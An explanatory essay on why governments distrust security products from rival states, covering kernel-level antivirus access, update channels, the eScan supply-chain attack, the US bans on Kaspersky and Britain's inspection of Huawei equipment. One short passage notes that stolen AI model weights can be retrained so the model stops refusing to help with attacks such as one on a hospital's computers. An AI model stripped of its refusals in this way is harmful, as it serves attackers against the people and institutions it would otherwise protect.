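# Distrust of security technology supplied by a rival state, from Kaspersky to Nvidia's chips

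## Why a security product can also be used to spy

Governments often refuse to buy, or even allow, security technology from a rival state. A product that guards a computer, phone network or chip usually needs deep access to it, and the same access could be used to help an attacker. A rival supplier, meaning a company or agency under the jurisdiction of a state that the buyer's government treats as an adversary, can therefore look dangerous even when nobody has caught it doing anything wrong.

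The best-known disputes concern Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company; Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment; Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines; and the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. In 2026 China acted against American security software and against Claude Code, a programming tool from the American AI company Anthropic. Decades earlier, nuclear powers faced the related question of whether to share the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon.

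### What the products can see and do

The kernel is the core of an operating system such as Windows and has total control over the machine. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user mode, and have to ask it for files, memory and network connections. Security companies have traditionally put part of their antivirus software inside the kernel, and Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why. A component there can start early enough to catch malware that hides in the start-up process. Windows notifies it when a program creates or changes a file or starts a new process, and the component can block the action. Even an attacker with administrator rights will struggle to switch it off.

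Running in the kernel also lets security software end a malicious process before it does anything, according to the Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich, cited in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive (Geller, 2026). Software in user mode, he says, is notified only after the process has started, which may be too late.

Privileged access is permission to read, change or stop almost anything on a machine. A security program with this access can open every new file to compare it with known malware, but it could also open the file for some other purpose. Its instructions determine what it does, and they change all the time because attackers change their methods.

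Two flows of data keep the instructions current. One is telemetry, the data that a product sends back to its maker about the machine it runs on. Kaspersky collects it through the Kaspersky Security Network. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), which banned the company's antivirus software in the United States, participating machines send in data about suspicious files and applications, which Kaspersky selects using indicators that it can change daily. This helps protect customers because once Kaspersky has seen a new piece of malware on one machine, it can recognise it on the others. The department worried that the indicators could just as well pick out files of interest to an intelligence service. It also said the system could gather other information, including the machine's location, its running applications, some of the websites its user had visited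 and the names of user accounts.

Updates travel the other way, from the maker to the customer's computer. The BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022), a warning from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, describes the link between antivirus software and its maker's servers as permanent, encrypted and impossible to check. The link is encrypted because a criminal could otherwise tamper with an update in transit, but the encryption also prevents the customer from seeing what is sent.

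An accident in 2024 gave some idea of how much power the update channel carries. On 19 July the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a small update meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, The Hacker News (2024) reported. The update contained a fault, and because the software that read it ran in the kernel, Windows machines crashed, more than 8 million of them by Geller's account. The update was available for 78 minutes. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but CrowdStrike said the fault arrived through a separate channel for rapid updates, in a file that held configuration data and no program code.

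Microsoft has since begun to move security products out of the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next*, from November 2026, announces a Windows platform that lets them run in user mode, with the first products from other companies due by the end of the year. This should make crashes less severe, but it does much less for a buyer who fears espionage, because the products will still be able to monitor and block activity in files and processes. The Commerce Department's 2024 statement that antivirus software "necessarily operates at the kernel level" may soon be out of date, but most of the department's argument would still hold.

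Other kinds of equipment get their power in different ways:

- Network equipment, such as routers and mobile base stations, carries other people's traffic. It has to read the address on each packet of data in order to forward it, so whoever controls the equipment can learn who is communicating with whom, and can read the content too if the users have not encrypted it. It can also copy, divert or drop traffic. Operators run thousands of these devices from a distance, which means that the devices must accept commands and new software over the network.
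- An encryption device receives a message before scrambling it. It does not need any link to its maker to be dangerous. If the maker has quietly weakened the way the device scrambles messages or generates keys, anyone who knows the weakness can intercept the scrambled message by ordinary means and read it. To the customer the device appears to work perfectly.
- Chip firmware is the small program, stored in a chip or beside it, that runs before the operating system and underneath it. It sets such things as power and clock speed. Many chips will load only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, which stops a criminal from replacing it and also leaves the maker as the one party that can. Antivirus software on the same machine usually has a poor view of what the firmware is doing.

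### One update channel, three uses

eScan is an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. On an ordinary day its users' machines contact a MicroWorld server and download protection against new malware, along with repairs to the program itself.

On 20 January 2026 attackers broke into one of eScan's regional update servers and left a malicious file there, which customers' machines fetched automatically. According to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026), the file replaced a genuine eScan component and installed a program that reported to the attackers' servers and could fetch and run further instructions from them. It also stopped eScan from receiving updates, then wrote the current date into the file where eScan records its last update, so the product would have looked up to date to a user who checked.

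MicroWorld could not send a repair through a channel that no longer worked. SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack* reports that customers had to contact technical support for a clean-up tool. The company disputes how serious the attack was. It told SecurityWeek that the attack lasted about two hours and affected a small part of its customer base, and that it had found no sign of further malware, stolen data or remote access. Kaspersky, a competitor, used its own telemetry to identify hundreds of machines with attempted infections. Its analysis of the code is good evidence of what the attackers could do, but does not establish that they took anything.

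Thieves cut the channel in this case, but a supplier could do the same by not sending updates. The buyer's own government could also do it by banning them, as the Commerce Department did when it barred Kaspersky from updating its antivirus software on American machines from 29 September 2024.

### Four questions that disputes run together

Distrust of a supplier raises four separate questions: whether the supplier could do harm, whether its government could compel it to, whether it has done so, and whether anyone could tell. People who argue about a particular product often answer one of these and think they have answered another.

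A supplier whose product has privileged access could nearly always do harm, even unwillingly, whatever country it comes from. The BSI listed four possibilities for a Russian company during the war in Ukraine: it might attack by choice, attack under duress, have spies in its systems without knowing it, or become a tool for attacks on its own customers. The last of these had already happened to an American company. HSToday reported that US federal agencies used Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in Orion in early 2020, and SolarWinds then distributed it in a routine update. A rule against Russian suppliers would not have prevented this. An estimated 18,000 customers received the code, but the company's chief executive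 said in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that far fewer were actually affected.

A supplier's home country matters because its government may have the legal power or leverage to compel the supplier's help. The Commerce Department argued that Russian law obliges companies to assist the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and noted that Kaspersky had not disputed this. A Chinese buyer can likewise ask whether American law obliges an American supplier to assist US security agencies.

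Showing that a supplier has done harm takes different evidence from showing that it could, and governments have often acted without publishing evidence of harm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) pointed out that the BSI advised against Kaspersky's products without proof of a concrete threat from them. The Commerce Department's published reasoning also rests on what Russia could do through the company. This may be a sensible way to decide what to install in a ministry, since a buyer does not have to wait for harm before changing suppliers. A ban made on these grounds is not a finding of guilt, though the public may well take it as one.

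A lack of evidence against a supplier should count in its favour only to the extent that someone could have detected the harm. Outside experts can inspect a product's code, within limits, but some kinds of misuse would leave no trace there. In an example given by the Commerce Department, Kaspersky could tell Russian hackers which machines run which vulnerable programs, and the hackers could attack those machines without Kaspersky having to plant malware.

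### What the accusation is

Calling a product "unsafe" can mean at least five things: it copies its owner's data, it reveals a device's location, someone can shut the device down remotely, the supplier may withhold updates, or the product contains an accidental flaw that others exploit. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a product may have one of these problems without the others.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older Dutch one in a chamber inside a mountain, to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send video from the bus. However, Yutong had digital access to the control systems for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use it to affect the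 bus. Ruter did not accuse Yutong of having stopped a bus. Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Yutong replied, in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that updates need the operator's approval and do not affect the vehicle's controls, which contradicts Ruter's account of what Yutong can do.

Tracking may not harm a machine's contents, but it can still matter a great deal to an owner such as an army or a smuggler. Withheld updates are perhaps the hardest of the five to prove. The Commerce Department feared that Kaspersky might delay protection for chosen customers, which it could do without sending anything malicious to their machines. Accidental flaws turn up in products from every country. In June 2026, *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported one in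 Microsoft's own antivirus that gave attackers full control of the machine. An engineer who wanted to help a spy agency could plant a flaw that looked exactly like an honest mistake.

Strictly, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system that its owner has not agreed to, but official definitions vary. The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers any undocumented way of gaining access, which would include a test account that a programmer forgot to remove. A definition from a US congressional commission, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, requires the weakness to be deliberate. Accusers often apply the word even to access that the customer knew about, such as an ordinary update channel, which a supplier can still misuse.

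A kill switch disables a device remotely without its owner's consent. A law could openly require one, so a kill switch is not necessarily secret, as a backdoor is. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain either. It distinguishes a kill switch from the feature for erasing a lost phone because the phone's owner controls that feature.

### Why a rival's help might be worth having

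Buyers can usually avoid these problems by choosing another supplier, but advanced AI may provide a reason to consider a rival's help anyway. The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the weights is much like copying any other large file. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses to help with, for example, an attack on a hospital's computers.

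Two rival states might each be happy to steal the other's AI model weights, but they have much less reason to want a ransomware gang or terrorist group to get either set, because such a group could use either model against both states. A state with better ways of guarding weights might therefore gain by sharing some of its methods with its rival, if it could find ones that were safe to share. The rival would have to decide whether to use an adversary's security technology to protect some of its most closely guarded files.

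## Kaspersky: the American bans on a Russian antivirus company

The United States ordered Kaspersky's products off federal computers in 2017 and banned their sale throughout the country in 2024. Eugene Kaspersky founded the Moscow-based company and was still running it at the time of the 2024 ban. In 2017 more than 60% of its $633 million in annual sales came from the United States and Western Europe, according to *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. Its customers had included nearly two dozen US government agencies, including the State Department and the Department of Defense. This Western business gave the company a strong commercial reason not to spy on its customers, though that might not have mattered much if the Russian government had insisted that it do so.

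### The files on the home computer

The best-known allegation against Kaspersky concerns a developer in the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The developer, Nghia Hoang Pho, took classified material home on paper and in digital form between 2010 and March 2015. A judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison for keeping it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, which does not mention Kaspersky. The connection comes from an unnamed US intelligence official, cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-US NSA employee sentenced to prison for exposing secrets* (2018), who identified Pho as the NSA employee in press reports about the company's antivirus software.

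Those reports appeared in October 2017. Lubold and Harris wrote in the Wall Street Journal (*Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense*, 2017) that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen details of how the United States breaks into foreign networks and defends its own. Their anonymous sources said the hackers appeared to have targeted the man's computer after identifying the files through his Kaspersky software. The theft took place in 2015, according to DW's summary of the story, *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017).

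A few days later the New York Times reported that some of this information had come from Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014. From there they watched Russian government hackers use the company's access to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. The newspaper's sources were also anonymous, and it reported that it was unclear what role, if any, Kaspersky's staff had played.

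Kaspersky published its own version in November 2017, in Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. It involves no search for secrets:

1. In 2014 the company's analysts were studying a group of hackers that they called Equation, which journalists and researchers have linked to the NSA. The analysts wrote signatures, the patterns that antivirus software looks for in files, to find more of the group's malware.
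2. From September 2014 these signatures matched files on a computer in or near Baltimore. The file locations suggested that a developer of Equation's tools had plugged in one or more removable drives. The software flagged 37 different files over about two months.
3. The software automatically sent the flagged files to Kaspersky. Some were inside a compressed archive, so it sent the whole archive, including documents that had not matched any signature.
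4. An analyst opened the archive and found malware, what looked like the malware's source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who asked for the archive to be deleted. The company says it kept only the malicious programs.

If this is right, the product did roughly what its customers pay for. The NSA's tools were malware, and the employee had put them on a computer running antivirus software. Kaspersky says security companies often request a whole archive when part of it is malicious, because attackers use archives to deliver their programs.

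In both accounts, Kaspersky's software found NSA files on the home computer, but the accounts differ on what happened next. Fortune (2017) reported that the company told Reuters no third party had seen the source code. Kaspersky's later investigation found no sign that the material had left its network. It is hard to give this much weight, because Kaspersky did not notice the Israeli intruders until mid-2015, by which time they had stolen passwords and copied emails and documents. Having missed one intelligence service for months, it could have missed another, and it is not clear whether anyone copied the archive before Kaspersky deleted it.

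Kaspersky also suggested another way Russian hackers might have got the files. On 4 October 2014 the computer's owner installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor. The company says he must have switched off its antivirus to run the copy, because the product would have blocked it. Criminals could buy this malware on Russian forums. Over two months the antivirus also raised 121 alerts on the machine that were unrelated to Equation. This makes it quite plausible that hackers stole the files without Kaspersky's help, but it does not explain what the Israelis reportedly saw.

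The Intercept (2017) mentioned speculation that Russian intelligence had carried out the reported searches by giving search terms to the company or to a mole inside it, or by hijacking the software without anyone's help. It also pointed out that the press stories did not explain how the Israelis could tell government hackers from Kaspersky employees. Hijacking was a realistic possibility. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been studying Kaspersky's software since at least 2008 in the hope of subverting it, and the NSA banned its analysts from using the product largely because the agency had exploited antivirus software in its own operations abroad.

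Kaspersky checked its signature database and reported that no signature had ever looked for known classification markings. It did find a 2015 signature containing the patterns "secret" and "pass", which an analyst had written to catch TeamSpy, a spying program that looked for files with such names. The company suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen might have misunderstood its purpose. This could explain a suspicious screenshot, but the Times's sources described searches for the code names of American programmes, and the TeamSpy signature contains none.

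In its published answers about the incident, Kaspersky Lab offered to give all its data to an independent auditor. An audit might have confirmed which signatures the company had used, but it could not have ruled out that someone had copied the archive. The screenshots would be at least as useful, but the US government has not published them. Kaspersky admits that its software collected classified files, but the public evidence does not prove that the company collected them on Russia's behalf.

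### Removing Kaspersky from federal computers

The first ban came about three weeks before the newspaper stories. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued a binding order to federal agencies. DHS's *BOD 17-01* gave them 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan how to remove them. After 90 days, agencies were to start removing the products unless DHS decided otherwise based on new information. By mid-November, 96 of the 102 agencies had completed the search, and the other six were very small and short of staff.

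The order had some large gaps. It did not address Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and it exempted the company's training and its reports on hackers. It also did not apply to national security systems, such as those that handle classified intelligence, or to certain military systems.

Manfra (2017), a Homeland Security official, gave Congress the department's reasons that November in *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security Binding Operational Directive 17-01*. She cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel the company's help, and the deep access that any antivirus product has to a computer. She said that choosing an antivirus product was "ultimately based in trust", and the department did not trust Kaspersky. The law allowed the department to act on a "reasonably suspected" risk,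 so it did not need to show that anyone had misused the software.

At the hearing, the committee's chairman asked Manfra whether Kaspersky products had led to breaches of American systems. According to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, she first declined to answer in public, then said the department had no conclusive evidence of a breach. When he asked about the NSA employee, she referred him to the NSA. A Defense Department official told the same hearing that the Pentagon had decided against Kaspersky some years earlier because of intelligence she could not discuss. The Times had reported that the order drew largely on what the Israelis found. Officials may therefore have had better evidence than they could show, but outsiders cannot judge how good it was.

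The White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Robert Joyce, called the order a "risk-based decision" (Seldin, 2017, *US Orders Federal Agencies to Remove Kaspersky Products*). In its reply, Kaspersky Lab (2017) denied improper ties to any government and said that nobody had published credible evidence against it. The company later sued, arguing in its *Complaint* (Kaspersky Lab, 2017) that Homeland Security had relied mainly on uncorroborated news reports, including a segment from a cable television talk show.

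By then Congress had written its own ban into the annual defence act. An early Senate version covered only the Defense Department, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen proposed extending it to every federal agency. The wider ban became section 1634 of the act for the 2018 fiscal year, which the president signed in December 2017. From 1 October 2018 it barred federal agencies from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". This wording covered the embedded code that Homeland Security had left out.

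### The 2018 court ruling

Kaspersky's second lawsuit challenged section 1634 as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Kaspersky on 30 November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) wrote that section 1634 was "prophylactic, not punitive". The main test was whether the burden on the company could reasonably serve a purpose other than punishment. Protecting federal computers was plainly such a purpose. Congress had heard experts warn that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's access with or without the company's cooperation. In the court's view, Congress did not have to wait for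 a threat to cause provable harm.

Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure: giving the ban an end date, letting agencies keep the products if the company stopped operating in Russia, or relying on the ordinary rules for excluding federal contractors. The judges thought each alternative would either protect the government less well or hardly help Kaspersky. Exclusion under the contracting rules, for example, would have stopped new contracts but left existing software on federal machines.

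The company also complained that it was treated unequally, since other technology firms did business and had servers in Russia. The court answered that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's Russian ties as different in degree and kind, and could deal with the most urgent risk first. Kaspersky's last main argument was that the law branded it as disloyal. Judge Tatel replied that disgrace is much worse for a person, who has neighbours and a family, than for a company, whose reputation is a commercial asset.

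The judges did not decide whether Kaspersky had spied. The case ended before any trial of the facts, at a stage when they had to assume that the company's factual allegations were true. They also did not decide whether Homeland Security had relied on poor evidence. The court dismissed the lawsuit over the department's order because Section 1634 was broader than the order, so cancelling the order would not have won Kaspersky any business back.

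Judge Tatel emphasised that the government had stopped only its own use of the products and that everyone else could still buy them, which remained true for less than six years.

### The 2024 ban on sales to anyone

The Commerce Department can block technology deals with companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. It announced its first final determination under these rules, against Kaspersky, on 20 June 2024, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

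The process had taken almost three years. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and the Commerce Department subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022. Commerce delivered its initial findings in October 2023, and the company responded in January 2024 with objections and proposed remedies.

From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply its antivirus and cybersecurity products to Americans. From 29 September it could not send updates to existing customers or run the Kaspersky Security Network, its system for collecting telemetry, on their machines. A ban on reselling the software or including it in other products took effect the same day. The terms did not require customers to delete the program, but antivirus software soon becomes less effective without updates on new malware.

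The US Department of Commerce first argued that Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction. A Russian company holds the rights to Kaspersky's software, much of the development takes place in Russia, and the founder and majority owner lives there. The department cited a 2017 legal report, written for Homeland Security, as evidence that companies have a duty to assist the FSB. According to the report, they might even have to install FSB equipment for obtaining information stored on computers. Kaspersky had complained in 2017 of inaccurate assumptions about Russian regulations, but according to the department, it did not dispute in 2024 that it had this duty.

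The next concern was customers' data. Kaspersky argued that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated statistics or data that did not identify anyone. The department replied that the company's own licence agreements listed device identifiers, registration details and locations among the data it collected, and that someone could use these to identify a user. One service for finding a lost phone could also operate the phone's camera. Kaspersky had internal rules about who could see which data, but its managers could change them at any time.

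The department also feared sabotage, in which Kaspersky or the Russian government could use the software to install malicious programs or withhold protection from chosen customers. Kaspersky pointed to its safeguards against malicious code, but these did not address the department's worry that the company could tell hackers which machines were vulnerable. Kaspersky's scanning also gives it early knowledge of flaws in other companies' software.

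Resale made this harder to control. Other companies built Kaspersky's code into their own products and sometimes sold it under their own brands, a practice known as white-labelling. A buyer could install the code on a sensitive network without knowing it came from Kaspersky.

None of this rests on proven misuse, and the published reasons do not mention the NSA files. As an example of Russian hacking, the department cited American charges against six Russian military intelligence officers, but it did not connect them with Kaspersky. It kept a detailed appendix confidential because, it said, the appendix contained business information. The evidence it said it reviewed came from Kaspersky, public sources and unclassified government material. Secret intelligence may well have influenced officials, but the department did not claim to rely on it.

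Kaspersky could not refute this argument with a clean record, because the department had not accused it of a particular act. Good products would not help either, since the department wrote that the risk did not depend on how well the software caught viruses. Much the same argument would apply to any Russian company that sold similar software to Americans.

### Why the remedies did not satisfy the department

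Kaspersky had been trying to reassure its customers since October 2017, when it announced its Global Transparency Initiative. It moved much of its customers' threat data to servers in Switzerland. It also opened transparency centres, the first in Zurich, where governments and business customers could review the source code, the human-written program behind the product. In its 2024 submissions it offered changes to its American operations and staffing, and several technical measures whose details remain confidential.

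Moving the servers to Switzerland put them beyond the physical reach of Russian police, but an employee in Moscow with the right password could still read what was on them. The Commerce Department made a similar objection to the staffing proposals, which would have left employees in Russia with access to the company's systems. It indicated that changes in the United States would do little unless Kaspersky cut the American business off from its foreign operations. The company could hardly do this and keep selling the same product, since its engineers abroad wrote the software and the virus signatures.

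Even stopping the flow of data to Kaspersky might not have been enough. The company sold Kaspersky Private Security Network, which it advertised as providing threat information inside a customer's own infrastructure, but in 2017 Homeland Security listed it among the products to remove.

Source-code review can help with a different fear, that the program contains a permanent backdoor. The department did not discuss the transparency centres' reviews in its published reasons, but those reasons show why it would have found them insufficient. Engineers could design a weakness into the code, and most of the design work happened outside the United States. A review done in March reveals little about an update sent in April. Reviewers would also need to know that customers were running the same program they had read, a problem that British inspectors of Huawei's equipment worked on for years.

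Such reviews can make other customers nervous too. At the 2017 hearing a congressman raised a Reuters report about ArcSight, an American security program used by the US military. To sell the program to Russia's public sector, its maker had let a Russian defence agency review the source code. The congressman worried that the Russians might have found flaws they could use against American forces.

Kaspersky argued that its signatures were already checked both inside and outside the company. A separate internal group had to approve each signature an analyst wrote. Competitors and independent researchers regularly took apart released signatures and would have noticed one that searched for secret documents. This is a real safeguard for signatures that go out to everyone. It would work less well against an instruction sent to a few machines, or against the threat indicators in the Kaspersky Security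 Network, which the company could change daily.

Inspecting what Kaspersky sends would not reveal an update it had withheld, and the department said the proposed measures did not address this risk at all.

The department also held Kaspersky's proposed safeguards to a high standard. In rejecting the proposals on customer data, it observed that none of them was "completely effective", alone or in combination. Hardly any security measure is, and federal agencies accept imperfect safeguards from American suppliers every day. The department might reasonably reply that it can demand less of suppliers that the Russian government cannot command. But in that case the safeguards were never likely to decide the outcome, and Kaspersky could have satisfied the department only by ceasing, in practice, to be a Russian company.

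### Other governments, and the ban since 2024

Several American allies acted against Kaspersky but left private buyers free to choose its software. In December 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments never to use Russian antivirus products on systems that handle information classified as secret or above. It also talked to Kaspersky about checks that might keep British data from the Russian state. Germany's BSI issued its public warning in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the warning was not binding. Canada removed the software from government phones in October 2023, and said it had no evidence that government information had been lost. Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products in February 2025.

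Kaspersky announced that it would start closing its US operations on 20 July 2024 because the business was no longer viable, the trade-law blog International Trade Insights reported. The Commerce Department also put three Kaspersky entities on a trade blacklist, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on company executives, though not on Eugene Kaspersky, according to WTTL's *Commerce Adds Kaspersky to Blacklist*.

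The 2024 ban has no expiry date, so it continues unless the Commerce Department withdraws it or a court overturns it. The department exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, training and purely informational consulting, so a later note on DHS's page about the 2017 order is not quite right in describing the ban as having no exceptions. American security teams can still learn from the company's research, including its 2026 analysis of the attack on eScan, but they can no longer buy its antivirus software.

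## Huawei: what years of inspection in Britain did and did not settle

Huawei mainly supplies the equipment that phone and broadband companies use to run their networks, rather than security products. It is included here because Britain ran the longest public attempt to make equipment from a rival state's supplier trustworthy by inspecting it. From 2010, engineers with high-level security clearance examined Huawei's products in Oxfordshire. They reported hundreds of flaws, which the British authorities did not blame on the Chinese state. The government still decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks, after new American rules threatened the company's supply of chips.

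### The American measures and the NSA's operation

The United States never had much confidence in inspection. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives published a report on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. It recommended keeping both companies out of government systems and urged private network operators to buy elsewhere. The committee complained that Huawei had not fully explained its ties to the Chinese government and the Communist Party, but it published no proof that the company had spied through its equipment. It also doubted that testing equipment before use would help, because nobody could expect to find every flaw in such complex products, least of all one planted by a clever insider.

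Section 889 of the American defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, which became law in August 2018, stopped federal agencies from buying systems that relied on Huawei or ZTE equipment. It also barred them from signing contracts with companies that used such equipment, even if the companies used it only for work unconnected with the government. This went further than the 2017 law against Kaspersky, which had left private companies free to use its products. Later measures helped small American phone companies pay to replace Huawei equipment and, from November 2022, blocked approval of new Huawei network products for sale in the United States.

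Huawei challenged section 889 in a Texas federal court in March 2019. Like Kaspersky, it argued that Congress had punished a named company without a trial. The judge ruled against Huawei in February 2020 without needing to decide whether it had ever spied. Drawing on the Kaspersky decision, he held that Congress was protecting government networks rather than punishing anyone.

By then the public knew that the NSA had investigated Huawei on its own. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. It wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to understand the company's products well enough to spy on foreign customers who used them. According to Der Spiegel, the NSA copied internal emails and the source code of some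 products.

The published documents left open whether Huawei had military links, but they showed that a foreign intelligence service could get inside the company without its help, as Israel had done with Kaspersky. Even an honest Huawei might therefore be an unsafe supplier. The NSA's operation also gave other countries a reason to be wary of American warnings, since the agency had been trying to exploit Huawei's equipment in much the way American politicians feared China would.

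### The evaluation centre in Banbury

In 2005 BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei as a supplier for a major network upgrade. In 2010 Huawei and the British government agreed on how to provide "reasonable assurance" that Huawei's growing role did not threaten national security, according to the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board, which later supervised the scheme. Huawei opened the centre in Banbury that November.

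Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff. This worried Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which concluded in June 2013 that the centre's benefits did not outweigh the risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves", as reported in ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The committee also asked why the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after the BT contract. In its response, the UK Government (2013) agreed that no telecoms system can be totally invulnerable and that what matters is how the risks are managed.

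The committee wanted the intelligence agency GCHQ to employ the centre's staff, or at least wanted the government to strengthen its oversight of the centre and have more say in choosing the staff. A review by the National Security Adviser, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), led to the weaker remedy. Huawei continued to employ the staff, and an oversight board began work in early 2014.

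A senior GCHQ official chaired the board and from 2016 also ran the new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ. The deputy chair came from Huawei. Other members represented Huawei's British business, HCSEC itself, government departments and telecoms operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

Several other rules were meant to keep the centre independent:

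- All permanent staff needed the level of security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they had it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.
- GCHQ led the choice of director. When the post fell vacant, its head of cyber security chaired the interview panel, which also included a GCHQ technical director and Huawei's global head of cyber security. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) records that they chose David Pollington, who came from Microsoft, and that Huawei then ratified the appointment in Shenzhen.
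- The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year, at the government's expense. They checked its budget, hiring and reporting, but not the quality of its technical work or who could get into its building and computers.

The auditors found only minor problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei was late delivering 5 of the 30 pieces of hardware the centre requested, and it received three inspection reports, all on low-impact flaws, before the government or the operators did. The board's increasingly critical reports are a better sign of independence, and its members, including Huawei's executives, approved them unanimously.

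HCSEC could examine any Huawei product in use or on order in Britain that the NCSC considered relevant to national security. Its engineers read source code, scanned it with their own tools and tested equipment on copies of operators' networks. The aim was to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years. When the engineers found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until the operators had protected themselves, and they used this delay in 2019.

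### What the board reported

The board's confidence fell as the centre grew and inspected more:

- 2015: About 30 staff completed 10 product evaluations and 4 evaluations of operators' wider installations. The board concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this for the following year in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).
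- 2017: The centre completed 27 product evaluations. In its *Annual Report 2018*, the HCSEC Oversight Board reduced its verdict to "limited assurance". The inspectors could not connect the code they read with the software in British networks, and some of Huawei's products contained another company's software that would lose its regular support in 2020, often well before the products themselves were due to retire.
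- 2018: A staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the HCSEC Oversight Board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and saw no material progress on the previous year's problems.
- 2019: The centre had 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations. The number of reported problems rose significantly. The NCSC put this down to better inspection and some especially badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products were getting worse. The verdict in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* was again limited assurance.
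- 2020: The pandemic kept inspectors out of their secure building, and product evaluations fell to 24. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded "no overall improvement" towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

In 2018, for example, the inspectors compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections, from four different releases, along with 304 partial copies. The newer version had only 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

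Huawei also had rules against using certain functions that copy data in memory without checking that it fits, an error that attackers can sometimes exploit to take over a machine. In the software for one circuit board that handled untrusted traffic, the inspectors found more than 600 direct uses of unsafe copying functions, about 11% of all direct uses of copying functions. Some of the source code used a function with "safe" in its name that called an unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

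Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but thought Huawei had yet to specify how it would be spent. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to broadband, and operators had to take emergency measures. The equipment had already been through Huawei's improvement programme. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but the fix added a command that could switch off other layers of protection.

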